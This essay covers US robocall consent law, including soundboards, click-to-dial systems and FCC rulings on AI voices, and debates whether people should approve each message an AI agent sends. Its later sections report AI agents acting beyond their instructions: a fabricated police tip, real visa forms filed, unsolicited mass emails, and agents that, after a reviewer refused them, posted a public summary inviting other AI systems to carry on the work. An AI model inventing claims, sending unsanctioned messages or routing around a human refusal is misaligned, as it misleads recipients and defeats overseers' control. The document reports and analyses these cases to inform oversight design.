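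FTC staff withdrew the 2009 letter on 10 November 2016 and gave companies until 12 May 2017 to adjust. They concluded that many soundboard calls were not "a normal, continuous, two-way conversation" with a live person, as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Soundboard Association v. FTC*. They also reasoned that the regulation covers prerecorded messages and that soundboard calls deliver them, which would be true even if an attentive operator handled one call at a time.

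The evidence about juggling explains why the staff lost confidence in human control. However, complaints cannot show how common the practice was, because people who had a satisfactory conversation or never noticed the recordings had little reason to write to the FTC.

The Soundboard Association, an industry group, sued to keep the 2009 position and lost in the trial court in April 2017. A year later the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because an informal staff letter was not the agency's final decision, according to Justia's *Soundboard Association v. FTC* (2018). The appeals court therefore did not decide whether the staff had been right about soundboards.

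The FCC's consumer bureau took the same view of the TCPA in December 2020. Companies had asked it to exempt soundboard calls, arguing that a live operator chose the clips. The bureau refused because the customer still hears a prerecorded voice, and the Act requires consent for such calls.

The law came to treat a soundboard operator's call as a robocall and a clicker's call as a manual one, even though the operator usually exercises more judgment. The operator has to understand a question and pick a suitable reply, while the clicker may only press a button beside a number. The law treats them differently because Congress regulated dialing equipment and recorded voices separately. Having a person start a call can keep it from being autodialed, but recordings do not become live speech because a person selects them.

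### Facebook v. Duguid

In April 2021 the Supreme Court made the click much less important in federal law. Noah Duguid had received texts from Facebook warning of attempts to log in to his account, although he said he had never had one. Facebook sent these alerts automatically to numbers it had stored, which was enough under *Marks* to make its system an autodialer. In *Facebook v. Duguid*, the Court ruled for Facebook without dissent, holding that an autodialer must use a random or sequential number generator either to store or to produce phone numbers.

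The Court also declined to make the definition depend on human intervention. It reasoned in a footnote that all devices need some, and it did not want judges to have to decide how much automation is too much.

Most businesses call customers, debtors or sales leads from a list. After *Duguid*, equipment that can only dial from such a list is generally not an autodialer under the TCPA, even if no one clicks to start each call. Hilton could in principle have replaced its clickers with software without needing consent under the autodialer provision, as long as a live agent spoke to whoever answered. The do-not-call rules would still have applied to its sales calls.

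In 2022 the Ninth Circuit relied on *Duguid* in holding that the LiveVox platform was not an autodialer, according to Mintz's *TCPA Litigation Update* (2022). Lawsuits over click-to-dial systems have not quite ended. In January 2026 a federal court in California ruled in *Wofford v. Portfolio Recovery Associates* that one such system, from LiveVox, was not an autodialer. TCPAWorld's *NICE WIN!* (2026) cautioned that the plaintiff had no lawyer and no expert to examine the system, so the case adds little to the earlier ones.

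Whether a human clicks to start each call still matters under some state laws. In 2021 Florida began requiring written consent for sales calls and texts that use an automated system for "the selection or dialing" of telephone numbers. The system doesn't need a random number generator to be covered, so the law can apply to the list dialers that *Duguid* excluded from the federal rule. In 2023 the legislature narrowed the law by changing "or" to "and", so the system must both select and dial the numbers.

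The 2021 wording of Florida's statute would probably have covered Hilton's calls because its software selected the customers, even though a worker clicked to launch each call. The 2023 wording covers only systems that both select and dial numbers automatically, and Hilton could argue that its workers did the dialing. An opponent could answer, as Glasser did, that a server dialed every number. The statute does not define an automated system, so a seller that calls people in Florida has a reason to keep having workers launch each call.

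### What a click is worth

Both sides in *Glasser* agreed that the law was the reason for the clickers. NCLC called them a device for evading the Act, while Hilton Grand Vacations (2021) told the Supreme Court that it had chosen "more expensive, less efficient equipment" to comply. Both descriptions can be true, because the company did what the test required and recipients still got calls much like those from an automatic dialer. According to NCLC, some calls had nobody on the line, and on others the recipient had to wait for a sales agent to pick up.

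A person can click to start a call without considering whether the company should make it, so the click proves only that someone was present when the call began. Maurice Collins had asked his loan agency to stop calling him, but the people clicking had no evident way to act on his request. The same weakness arises when somebody presses "approve" on every request from an AI agent without reading it.

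The best defence of the click is that it limits volume. Every call takes some of a worker's time, and the company has to pay for it. But the limit can be very loose. NCLC put Hilton's total at 15.9 million calls in six months, or about one a second, day and night. Suppose a clicker launches one call every five seconds. In a seven-hour day, that comes to

7 × 3,600 ÷ 5 = 5,040 calls.

At that rate, 25 clickers could launch about 16 million calls in 130 working days. Paying 25 people costs more than having one person press a button for the whole list, and even a few clickers might be too expensive for a small company. But needing clickers did not prevent a large seller from running a mass campaign, and five seconds is too short for a clicker to look into the recipient's history.

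If the software logs who clicked to launch each call, a manager can also trace a complaint to the worker responsible and ask what happened. This is useful when the worker had a real choice. If the worker could not see the recipient's history or skip the number, it makes more sense to hold the person who chose the list responsible, and the log may not name that person.

A company could make the click more meaningful by adding a skip button and showing the clicker when the customer last received a call and whether the customer had asked for the calls to end. It could then test whether clickers used this information by adding some numbers to the queue that nobody should call. If clickers launched calls to nearly all of those numbers, the company would know that they were rarely judging whether a call should be made.

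## AI-generated voices and the consent rule

### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a robocall in a voice that sounded like President Biden's. It used his catchphrase "What a bunch of malarkey", as Ramer reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). The message urged people to skip the primary and "save" their votes for the general election, although people who vote in a primary can still vote in November.

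Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted arranging the calls, which used an AI-generated voice. He had done some work for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals for the nomination, but said in an interview that he had acted alone, as Fortune (2024) reported. He later said he wanted to warn people about the dangers of AI. He also denied that the calls had suppressed turnout, pointing to Biden's easy win as a write-in candidate. The calls didn't change the winner, but they may still have kept some voters at home.

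The state charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the suppression law did not apply, according to Ramer's story, as published on infonews.ca. They also said he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message did not include Biden's name and Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all charges.

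The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. Akin Gump's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements* describes the offence as illegal "spoofed" robocalls, which display a false number. Kramer also faced civil damages, as Swenson reported in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

The criminal case depended on what the message said and whom it imitated. A claim under the TCPA's consent requirement is simpler, because it succeeds even if every word of the call was true. The FCC had already used the Act against political calls that did not involve AI, fining Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman about $5.1 million for robocalls they sent in 2020. The calls went to tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas and falsely warned that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection.

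### The FCC's ruling on AI voices

The FCC opened an inquiry into AI calls in November 2023, before the New Hampshire calls. On 2 February 2024 it unanimously adopted a declaratory ruling, which interprets existing law instead of adding a new rule. The ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), confirmed that the TCPA's restrictions on an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover current AI technologies that generate human voices. It took effect on 8 February. Twenty-six state attorneys general had supported this reading, and no commenter opposed it.

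The Act does not define "artificial". The FCC reasoned that AI voice messages are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". It also cited *Trim v. Reward Zone USA*, a 2023 appeals court decision that described an artificial voice as including one "originated by artificial intelligence". If an AI system plays recorded clips instead, the call uses a prerecorded voice and needs consent for that reason.

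The FCC was especially worried about voice cloning, which can persuade people that a relative or someone else they trust needs their help. It argued that a consent requirement lets people refuse such calls and alerts them to be wary of any they didn't agree to. The requirement does let people refuse calls from callers who obey the law, but its value as a warning is doubtful, because a grandmother who hears her grandson's voice has no reason to wonder whether she ever consented to artificial voices.

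The FCC accepted that some AI calls neither deceive nor annoy anyone, but it left the choice to the recipient.

The ruling also applies to an AI agent that phones a customer and composes answers to their questions during the call. This is true even though nobody recorded the answers and the call may feel much more like talking to a person than listening to a recording. The FCC refused to exempt technologies that claim to provide "the equivalent of a live agent". It relied on its earlier decision about soundboards, in which a human operator's choice of clips did not make the voice live. Humans have even less control over what the customer hears when an AI agent chooses its own words.

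The agent's call needs consent even if a person clicks to start it, because the customer still hears an artificial voice.

The Act restricts making calls, not answering them, so even under the ruling an airline can have an AI agent answer its customer service line without asking callers for permission. The ruling also does not change the consent rules for texts that AI writes, because texts contain no voice.

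### How a court might read "artificial"

Since *McLaughlin*, a court hearing a TCPA suit has to interpret the Act for itself and can reject the FCC's view. It would probably agree with the FCC about an ordinary voice agent, because Congress wrote "artificial or prerecorded". "Artificial" should therefore cover something other than recordings, and a computer-generated voice is the obvious candidate.

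A company might have a stronger argument under the Act's clause on residential landlines, which restricts using an artificial voice "to deliver a message". It could argue that an agent answering questions is having a conversation rather than delivering a message. That argument would be harder to make about mobile phones, because the clause on mobiles lacks those words. But an agent that calls a landline to sell insurance still has a message to deliver, even if it also answers questions.

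*Trim* gives the FCC only modest support. The case was about text messages, so the court did not have to decide how the Act treats an AI caller.

Cases are harder when a person and a machine produce the voice together. A salesperson might speak while software changes their accent, or someone who cannot speak might type each sentence for a computer to read aloud. The FCC's reasoning fits these cases less well than it fits an AI clone of a president's voice, because a person is speaking in the first case and has chosen every word in the second.

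### The proposal to make AI callers identify themselves

The FCC's rules require an artificial or prerecorded message to state who is responsible for the call, but not that the voice is AI-generated. Six months after its ruling, the FCC voted 5–0 to propose requiring that disclosure as well.

The August 2024 proposal, published as the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), would have defined an "AI-generated call" broadly. The definition covered outbound calls and texts that use computational technology or machine learning, including large language models, to produce a voice or text. Callers would have had to make two kinds of disclosure:

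- When asking for consent, they would say that it may include AI-generated calls. A written agreement would have to authorise AI content specifically.
- At the start of each call with an AI-generated voice, they would say that the call uses AI.

The first disclosure addresses a weakness in old consent forms. Someone who agreed in 2019 to "artificial or prerecorded" calls from a bank probably expected a recorded reminder. That consent can now cover an AI agent that asks questions, remembers the answers and tries to change the customer's mind. The FCC asked whether a new rule should leave existing consents unchanged, since many large companies rely on them. It also asked whether people should be able to refuse AI calls while accepting other robocalls.

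The proposal would also have exempted people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to make calls, as long as the calls contained no advertising. This suggests the FCC thought the Act might otherwise require these callers to get consent before phoning a friend.

The American Association of Political Consultants (2024) opposed the disclosure rules as too broad and a threat to protected speech. Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls* reports that the association warned that a voter might hang up while the disclosure was still being read out. That would hurt a campaign trying to raise turnout. But if many voters would hang up on learning that the caller was a machine, the information matters to them, and that is a reason to provide it.

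Consumer groups wanted the FCC to concentrate on the calls most likely to confuse people, while industry commenters saw no need for new rules yet, as Communications Daily reported in *Disagreements Remain on Need for AI-Specific Robocall Rules* (2024). The consumer groups' narrower approach has some merit, because the proposed definition mentions "predictive algorithms" and so could require a warning on a routine appointment reminder as well as on an agent imitating a person. People who heard the warning on every reminder might stop paying attention to it.

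The FCC has not adopted the proposal. Its *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), published that August, lists the proposal as a long-term action whose next step is "undetermined". The last recorded event is the end of the comment period in October 2024.

In December 2025, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the agency would consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules, according to *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025). Later that month, in a separate FCC inquiry, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, and two other organisations objected to overriding state AI laws, arguing that Congress never gave the FCC that power (EPIC, 2026). A federal standard for AI models might require developers to publish information about their systems without requiring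 that people who answer the phone be told the caller is a machine.

### The petition to exempt political calls

On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a right-leaning economic policy group, asked the FCC to let political callers use AI-generated or prerecorded voices on mobile phones without consent. The exemption would cover noncommercial political calls from anyone, not only from the Club for Growth. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) lists the conditions that the group offered to accept:

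- no more than three calls from the same caller to the same number in 30 days;
- an automated way to opt out, and a do-not-call list kept by each caller;
- no charge to the recipient for the call.

The FCC has exempted noncommercial recorded calls to residential landlines from the consent requirement since 1992, though these calls are already subject to the call limit and the opt-out duties. The Club for Growth wants the same treatment for calls to mobiles. A campaign can now play an AI-voiced message to a residential landline without consent but needs consent to play the same message to a mobile, a difference that is hard to defend on the basis of the message alone.

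The group also argues that the current rules "chill important political speech". It says AI calls would let campaigns speak to voters in more languages and would make polls more accurate by reaching more people. The language argument is fairly strong, since a small campaign may have no volunteers who speak Vietnamese or Somali. The polling argument is weaker, because calling more people improves a poll only if the people willing to answer an AI's questions resemble those who hang up.

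The consent rule makes some political speech more expensive but does not forbid any message, because a campaign can phone the same voters without consent if a volunteer dials by hand and speaks. An exemption for political calls might itself be unconstitutional. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down an exemption for calls collecting government debts because it favoured one subject over others, and left the rest of the ban on robocalls to mobiles in place. A charity might make the same objection to an exemption only for politics.

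The Club for Growth cites the FCC's existing exemptions for messages about parcels and bank accounts. But a delivery company contacts someone expecting a parcel, while political callers could contact nearly anyone.

Critics doubt that the limit of three calls would help much, because it applies to each caller separately. Rouzer, writing for the National Consumer Law Center in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (2026), calls it meaningless, given how many campaigns, political action committees and nonprofits could make calls. If 20 groups wanted to reach the same voter, they could make

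20 × 3 = 60 calls in 30 days,

or two a day. Callers would also have 10 days to honour an opt-out. A voter who objected to one group's calls on 25 October could still lawfully hear from that group on election day, 3 November.

The exemption would cover live conversations with a language model as well as recordings, which raises other objections. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told Swenson that an AI system could make false promises about a candidate or mislead voters with incomplete information. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for digital rights, warned that voters might not know how an agent was recording or reusing what they told it. Requiring consent would limit the number of people exposed to these problems but would not prevent either one, since an agent can still mislead someone who agreed to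 the call.

Harper's other objection is more directly about consent. He thought an exemption could remove a major deterrent, even though laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply to political calls. The Kramer trial partly supports him, because a prosecutor may fail to prove voter suppression even when the defendant admits making the calls, and lack of consent is usually much easier to prove.

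Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the FCC's three active commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". EPIC urged the FCC to reject the whole petition, arguing that unwanted political calls to mobile phones are at least as disruptive as other unwanted calls.

Comments closed on 19 October, 15 days before the 2026 midterm elections, and Swenson reported that the FCC could rule as early as late October. The petition was still pending on 20 October, according to The Dispute Index, and EPIC mentioned no decision when it described its objections on 30 October. A ruling after the election could still affect later campaigns.

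The FCC also asked for comments on a second petition in the same notice, *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). In it, Joe Shields asks the FCC to declare that a peer-to-peer texting system is an autodialer if it uses "a perfunctory human being" only to click "send" on thousands of texts an hour. That would reverse much of the bureau's 2020 ruling on such systems. Shields would also have to overcome *Duguid*, under which an autodialer must use a random or sequential number generator, because a system that texts people from a list generally doesn't have one.

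### A restaurant, a friend and 200 sales leads

Suppose a woman who runs a small bookkeeping business asks her AI agent to make 202 phone calls in an artificial voice. The agent will call a restaurant to book a table, call a friend's mobile to say dinner is at eight, and call 200 sales leads to offer the bookkeeping service.

The restaurant call probably needs no consent if the restaurant has an ordinary business landline, because the Act restricts artificial voices only on calls to residential landlines, mobiles and a few special kinds of line. If the owner takes bookings on a mobile, the agent needs consent, but it may not be able to tell which kind of phone it is calling. Advertising the mobile number for bookings may count as consent, since the FCC has long taken the view that people who give out a number for calls agree to receive them. A court could still ask whether the owner agreed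 to calls from a machine.

Calling the friend's mobile does require consent, even though the call is personal and sells nothing. Ordinary consent is enough, and the friend probably gave it by sharing her number. Whether she consented is less clear if the bookkeeper got the number from someone else. A lawsuit over a dinner invitation is unlikely, but the Act has no general exception for friends. The bookkeeper could easily get consent by asking, "Do you mind if my assistant rings you?", as long as she explains that the assistant is software.

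The sales calls carry the most legal risk. Suppose all 200 leads have mobiles, and the bookkeeper obtained their numbers in three ways:

| How she got the numbers | Leads | Is there valid consent? | Damages at $500 a call if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signed form that meets the FCC's requirements | 120 | Yes | None |
| People gave their numbers aloud at a trade fair | 50 | Not under the FCC's rules, but possibly in courts that follow *Bradford* | $25,000 |
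| A purchased list with no record of consent | 30 | No | $15,000 |

She could therefore owe $15,000 if a court accepted the trade fair conversations as consent, or $40,000 if it did not. The court could also triple the damages for wilful violations, and the do-not-call rules may add to the total. If the agent chose the phone numbers itself, she and the company that supplies the agent might also dispute which of them made the calls.

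Approving each call individually would not reduce these sums, because the 30 people on the purchased list would still hear an artificial voice without having agreed to it. After *Duguid*, the bookkeeper could generally avoid the problem by having the agent dial from the list and then speaking to the leads herself, although the do-not-call rules and state law would still apply.

On every call the Act covers, the agent must say who is responsible for the call, and on sales calls it must also offer a way to opt out.

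None of these requirements involves checking whether the agent is doing what the bookkeeper wanted. It could book tables at five restaurants to improve its chances of getting one, and the TCPA would not protect the four that lost a customer. It could also tell one of the 120 people who signed the form that the tax authorities have endorsed the bookkeeper's service, and the consent would still be valid. Other laws forbid the false claim, but someone would have to discover it before those laws could be enforced, and unless the agent kept a recording, the only evidence might be the customer's memory.

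## What AI agents send and when they ask first

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, an AI model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The model had made up the sighting, and the website gave no description of a suspect.

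Anthropic was running its own model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in an automated test. The model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Nobody had asked it to contact the police. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in to sites, open accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or make destructive submissions, but conceded that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

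Setting those limits in advance was a form of system-level approval, and it failed because nobody had foreseen this kind of message. A false murder tip could be called destructive because it might waste investigators' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, but the instructions left the model to decide what "destructive" meant.

The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators. The police did not explain why, and a more specific false tip might have reached the investigators.

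Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police, who had not known about it until then, complained of a "two-month delay", although the full delay was 81 days. Anthropic's records must have been good enough for somebody to find the tip eventually, but they could not protect the police while no one was checking the records.

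Requiring approval would almost certainly have stopped the message, provided the approver read it. The test had no outside user, so the approver would have been an Anthropic employee. The employee would have needed no knowledge of police work to reject it, because software that picks web pages at random cannot have seen a suspect in the street. The main difficulty would have been finding someone to read the request late on a Saturday, but the test could have waited until Monday.

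Requiring the recipient's consent would not have helped. The police website invites anyone with information to write, so the department had in effect already consented to tips from strangers.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October along with other unintended actions by its models. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). It was also changing its model training to make such behaviour less likely, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

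Cutting off a model's internet access is more reliable than asking a person to approve each message, because a model without a connection cannot send anything to an outside website. This suits tests that can use copies of web pages, but it would not suit a customer who wants an agent to answer real emails. Anthropic's restriction covers only its own evaluations.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard, which checks actions before they happen. A classifier, a program that sorts a model's actions into categories, looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. No one has to read every action, but the classifier can stop only what it recognises. The Philadelphia test deliberately sent the model to live web pages,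 so a classifier looking for escapes would probably not have blocked the tip.

### Visa applications from a practice exercise

Anthropic also reported that Claude had submitted forms to another government website instead of stopping before the last step. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) identifies the recipient as the State Department and says agents sent it 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, after practice environments failed to load.

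On that account, a form's wording might have been harmless on a practice site. The mistake was sending it to a real one, and an approver who saw only the completed fields could have assumed that the exercise was working normally. Someone at Anthropic would probably have stopped the applications if the approval request had included the web address and a note that the site was real.

If somebody had reviewed the May submissions soon after the agents sent them, Anthropic might have prevented the ones in August. Checking afterwards is more useful for a repeated mistake than for a single one, although it would have been too late for the first applications.

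Anthropic considered the real-world impact of all these cases minimal, and a government office probably loses little more than the time it takes to discard an incomplete visa application. The company still briefed the White House and notified each agency. According to Cross, a White House task force on AI then demanded that companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents. Faster disclosure would have shortened the nine days between Anthropic's discovery of the Philadelphia tip and its call to the police, but not the 72 days before the discovery.

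### Thank-you emails on Christmas Day

Agents can also annoy people with messages that contain nothing false. In AI Village, a public project that the US nonprofit Sage started in April 2025, several AI agents each use a computer to pursue open-ended goals. Sage first asked four agents to raise as much money for charity as they could. On Christmas Day it gave the agents a new goal: "Do random acts of kindness." The programmer Simon Willison traced an email sent that day back to the project.

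The email went to Rob Pike, who helped design the Go programming language and UTF-8, the internet's most widely used text encoding. It came from a sender calling itself "Claude Opus 4.5 Model" and praised his achievements, as Gizmodo reported, but it made Pike furious.

Other people received emails too. According to AI Village's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*, the agents interpreted their goal as "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". Two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained. The agents then began designing consent-based ways of being kind, including a prototype of an opt-in platform.

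Sage's staff set the goal, so they would have been the natural approvers, but requiring them to approve each email might not have stopped the campaign. A reviewer checking one polite note for mistakes might well have found none and approved it. The reviewer would have been more likely to object after seeing that the note was one of several hundred, all addressed to people who had never contacted the project.

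The email offended partly because a machine was offering thanks. Willison argued that thank-you notes from AI systems cannot possibly feel meaningful. If he is right, rewording the email would not have made it welcome, and a reviewer would have had to ask whether an agent should write to Pike at all.

Requiring recipients' consent would have dealt with this problem better than checking the content, because these emails, like robocalls, were intrusive whatever their content. The TCPA does not cover email, so its consent rule did not apply, but Sage could have achieved a similar result by letting its agents email only people who had written first or signed up.

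Such a rule would also have taken less work than reading every draft. If the agents wrote 300 emails, a staff member would need five hours to review them at a minute each. A rule against writing to strangers takes a few minutes to set up, though it would also block some messages recipients would have liked.

### Six emails in a minute

The blogger behind AI Weirdness often gets unsolicited emails about AI because her name comes up in searches for "AI writers". An AI agent sent her six within a minute, which she wrote people do not usually do. She describes an agent as a text generator whose output goes "straight into another program" instead of waiting in a window for the user to review it. Action-level approval restores that review by requiring the user's consent before the agent takes an action.

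The agent's user would have been the approver, and would probably have noticed six drafts to the same person if they appeared in one list. The repetition would have been easier to miss if each email had appeared in its own pop-up request. At 30 seconds per email, the user would have needed three minutes to review the six emails that the agent sent in one minute.

### When a refusal did not end the task

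In July 2026, while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, a human reviewer rejected something an agent had submitted, and the agent tried another route. On 28 July, AISI found that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations". Digital Trends reports that AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions and traced 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

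One agent made a submission on GitHub, a website where programmers share and edit code. After the reviewer rejected it, the agent publicly posted a summary of its progress and invited other automated systems to continue the work. AISI called this an attempt at prompt injection, which means planting text for an AI system to read and treat as an instruction. A separate agent later found the post, used it and continued the work.

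The GitHub reviewer could only accept or reject the submission after it arrived. AISI's staff could have stopped both messages before they were sent if the agents had needed permission for each one. They would have had to require permission for public posts as well as code submissions, because an agent that is refused in one place may try another. Anthropic found a similar pattern in its own cases, most of which involved what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

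The public summary would also have been hard to judge. A progress report looks harmless to a person skimming a queue of requests, but the danger came from what another agent might do after reading it. An approver would have needed to know that the post was addressed to machines.

AISI had given the models internet access and relaxed some of their safety protections. The 19 actions therefore show what these agents can do under test conditions, but they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary customer's agent would behave this way.

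The five cases differ in who could have approved the messages and in what that person would have needed to see.

| Messages | Possible approver | What the approver needed to see | Would approval probably have stopped them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False murder tip | Anthropic employee running the test | The text | Yes |
| Visa applications | Anthropic employee running the test | The web address, and that the site was real | Yes, if the request showed this |
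| Thank-you emails | Sage's staff | The number of emails, and that the recipients were strangers | Uncertain |
| Six emails in a minute | The agent's user | All six drafts together | Probably |
| Submission and post in the AISI test | AISI's staff | Each message, its intended reader and any earlier refusal | Yes, if approval covered every route |

These are cases that somebody noticed and made public, and four of the five came from tests or an experimental project, so they cannot show what share of agents' messages go wrong. A person who receives a slightly odd email from an agent may delete it without reporting it.

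### Which actions lead to a request

A product that asks for approval needs to recognise which actions require it. This is fairly easy when an agent has a separate tool for sending email, because the software can pause each time the agent uses the tool and show the user the draft. OpenAI's workspace agents, described earlier, can ask for permission before such steps.

Deciding when to ask is harder when the agent uses a web browser. The Philadelphia tip was in substance a letter to the police, but the model sent it by submitting a web form. Agents click similar buttons to search a catalogue, sort flights or close a cookie notice, and none of those clicks sends anyone a message. Suppose an agent clicks 200 buttons and three of them send messages. A product that asks for approval of every click makes 197 unnecessary requests, while one that asks only when the agent uses the email tool lets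 all three messages go out before the user has seen them.

Anthropic's instructions to Haiku also sorted actions by type. They covered purchases, accounts, logins and personal data, and the tip was none of these. A check for whether a click would deliver a message to someone outside the company would have caught the tip, but the software would have had to determine this from an unfamiliar page before the agent clicked.

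Whether an agent can start a task unprompted is also separate from whether it can finish one without approval. An agent that starts tasks unprompted, as OpenAI's Dots can, could notice an unanswered invitation, draft a reply, and still wait for the user to press "send". Another could act only on request and then send 50 emails without showing the user any of them. The second agent takes less initiative, but its user has less control over what other people receive.

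The default setting matters most to users who never change it. Suppose 100 teams each build an agent that sends email, and 30 of them look at the setting that makes the agent request approval before sending. At most 30 teams will review their agents' emails if the setting is off by default, while at least 70 will receive approval requests if it is on, although some may approve them without reading.

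When one approval setting covers every action, people are more likely to switch it off. A user who is tired of approving calendar entries may turn off all approval requests, including those that would have let them check an email to a customer before it was sent. With separate settings, the same user could let the agent change the calendar freely and still check its emails.

### What an approval rate measures

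The developer of an agent can easily count how often users approve its requests, but the resulting percentage says little about how carefully they read them. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 emails, of which 20 should not go out. An attentive user stops 18 of the 20 and also rejects five good drafts by mistake. That user's approval rate is

(1,000 − 18 − 5) ÷ 1,000 = 97.7 per cent.

A user who approves every email without looking has an approval rate of 100 per cent. That is only 2.3 percentage points higher than the first user's rate, although this user let through all 20 bad emails and the first user let through two.

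The approval rate also depends on the quality of the drafts. If the agent improves until only two of its 1,000 drafts are bad, an attentive user who stops only those two will approve 99.8 per cent. A developer that saw the rate climb from 97.7 to 99.8 per cent could not tell from that alone whether its agent had improved or its users had stopped reading the drafts.

Automatic approval, in which a user lets the agent proceed without asking, can be interpreted in the same two ways. If experienced users choose it more often than beginners, they may have learned which tasks the agent does well or grown tired of the requests. It would help to know how many serious mistakes the agent made in the tasks they stopped checking, and whether they resumed checking after one.

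Figures from coding agents need particular care because programmers have safeguards that message senders lack. A programmer who approves a bad change can often run tests that reveal the fault, and can restore the earlier version before anyone else uses the program, so approving changes quickly may be sensible. Someone who emails a customer has no equivalent test and cannot restore the customer's inbox. A high approval rate in coding therefore does not show that the same people would be careless with messages, or that they could safely review messages at the same speed.

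Researchers could measure attention to messages directly by asking office workers to review 100 drafted emails, including six with planted faults: two that contain a false statement, two addressed to the wrong person, and two that repeat an email already sent. Half of the workers would see only the text of each draft. The others would also see whether the address was new or familiar and how many emails had recently been sent to the same person. If the second group caught more of the misdirected and repeated emails but no more of the false statements, the developer would know that its approval request had been leaving out information that people could use. If neither group caught many faults, showing more information would not be enough.

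## Should a person approve each message an agent sends?

Suppose a law required a named, competent person to approve each external message before an AI agent sent it. The sender would have to record the approver's name, as a brokerage does for an advertisement. The approver would see the final text and the address, and would have to know enough about the subject to spot a serious fault. A refusal would also have to stop the agent from delivering the same message another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can find another route, as one did in AISI's test.

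This duty could cover every external message or only certain kinds, such as messages to the police, courts or journalists.

Some organisations already recommend or practise something close to the broad version. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency and not law, lists "sending communications" among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval. Ongage, an email marketing company, promises in *The Approval Gate* that its AI sends nothing "without a human's explicit yes". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks users to confirm actions with real-world consequences and to supervise it actively on sensitive sites such as email.

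Other companies want fewer approvals. The same document reports that Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced a person's approval with an automated check as the default in its coding agent for most subscribers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

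### Arguments for approval

Ongage argues that a person should approve each email because nobody can recall it once it's delivered. Reviewing a bad draft takes a minute, it says, but rebuilding trust after a bad email can take months. It calls the potential harm of not requiring approval "unbounded". Ongage sells a product with an approval step, so it has an interest in the argument, and "unbounded" is an overstatement. A reminder with the wrong room number wastes a few minutes of the recipient's time, and a business that treated every such error as a potential disaster could never send anything.

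There is a reason to check messages more strictly than changes to the user's own files, although none of these organisations has taken this position. People who let an agent tidy their own files have accepted the risk of losing them and can keep a backup, but someone whom an agent falsely accuses, or who receives an invoice with the wrong bank details, never accepted any risk. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who already works this way. He lets the agent write all his code without approving each step, but when it reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he checks each review himself.

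One reply is that nobody chose to receive mistakes made by human senders either. The argument therefore supports a special duty for agents only if they make more or worse mistakes than the people they replace, or send far more messages.

Approval could also make it easier to hold someone responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, works through 20 possible outcomes when an AI agent is involved in a crime. It finds someone clearly liable in only one and nobody liable in nine. In the other 10, liability depends on what a person knew, intended or neglected. A person who had approved a criminal message would find it hard to deny knowing about it.

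But recording an approver's name is little use if that person had no real choice, as may have been true of Hilton's clickers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that oversight already falls almost entirely on users, who lack the means to do it well. An approval law would need to hold the employer responsible too, or a business could blame its most junior reviewer for a system that nobody could have supervised.

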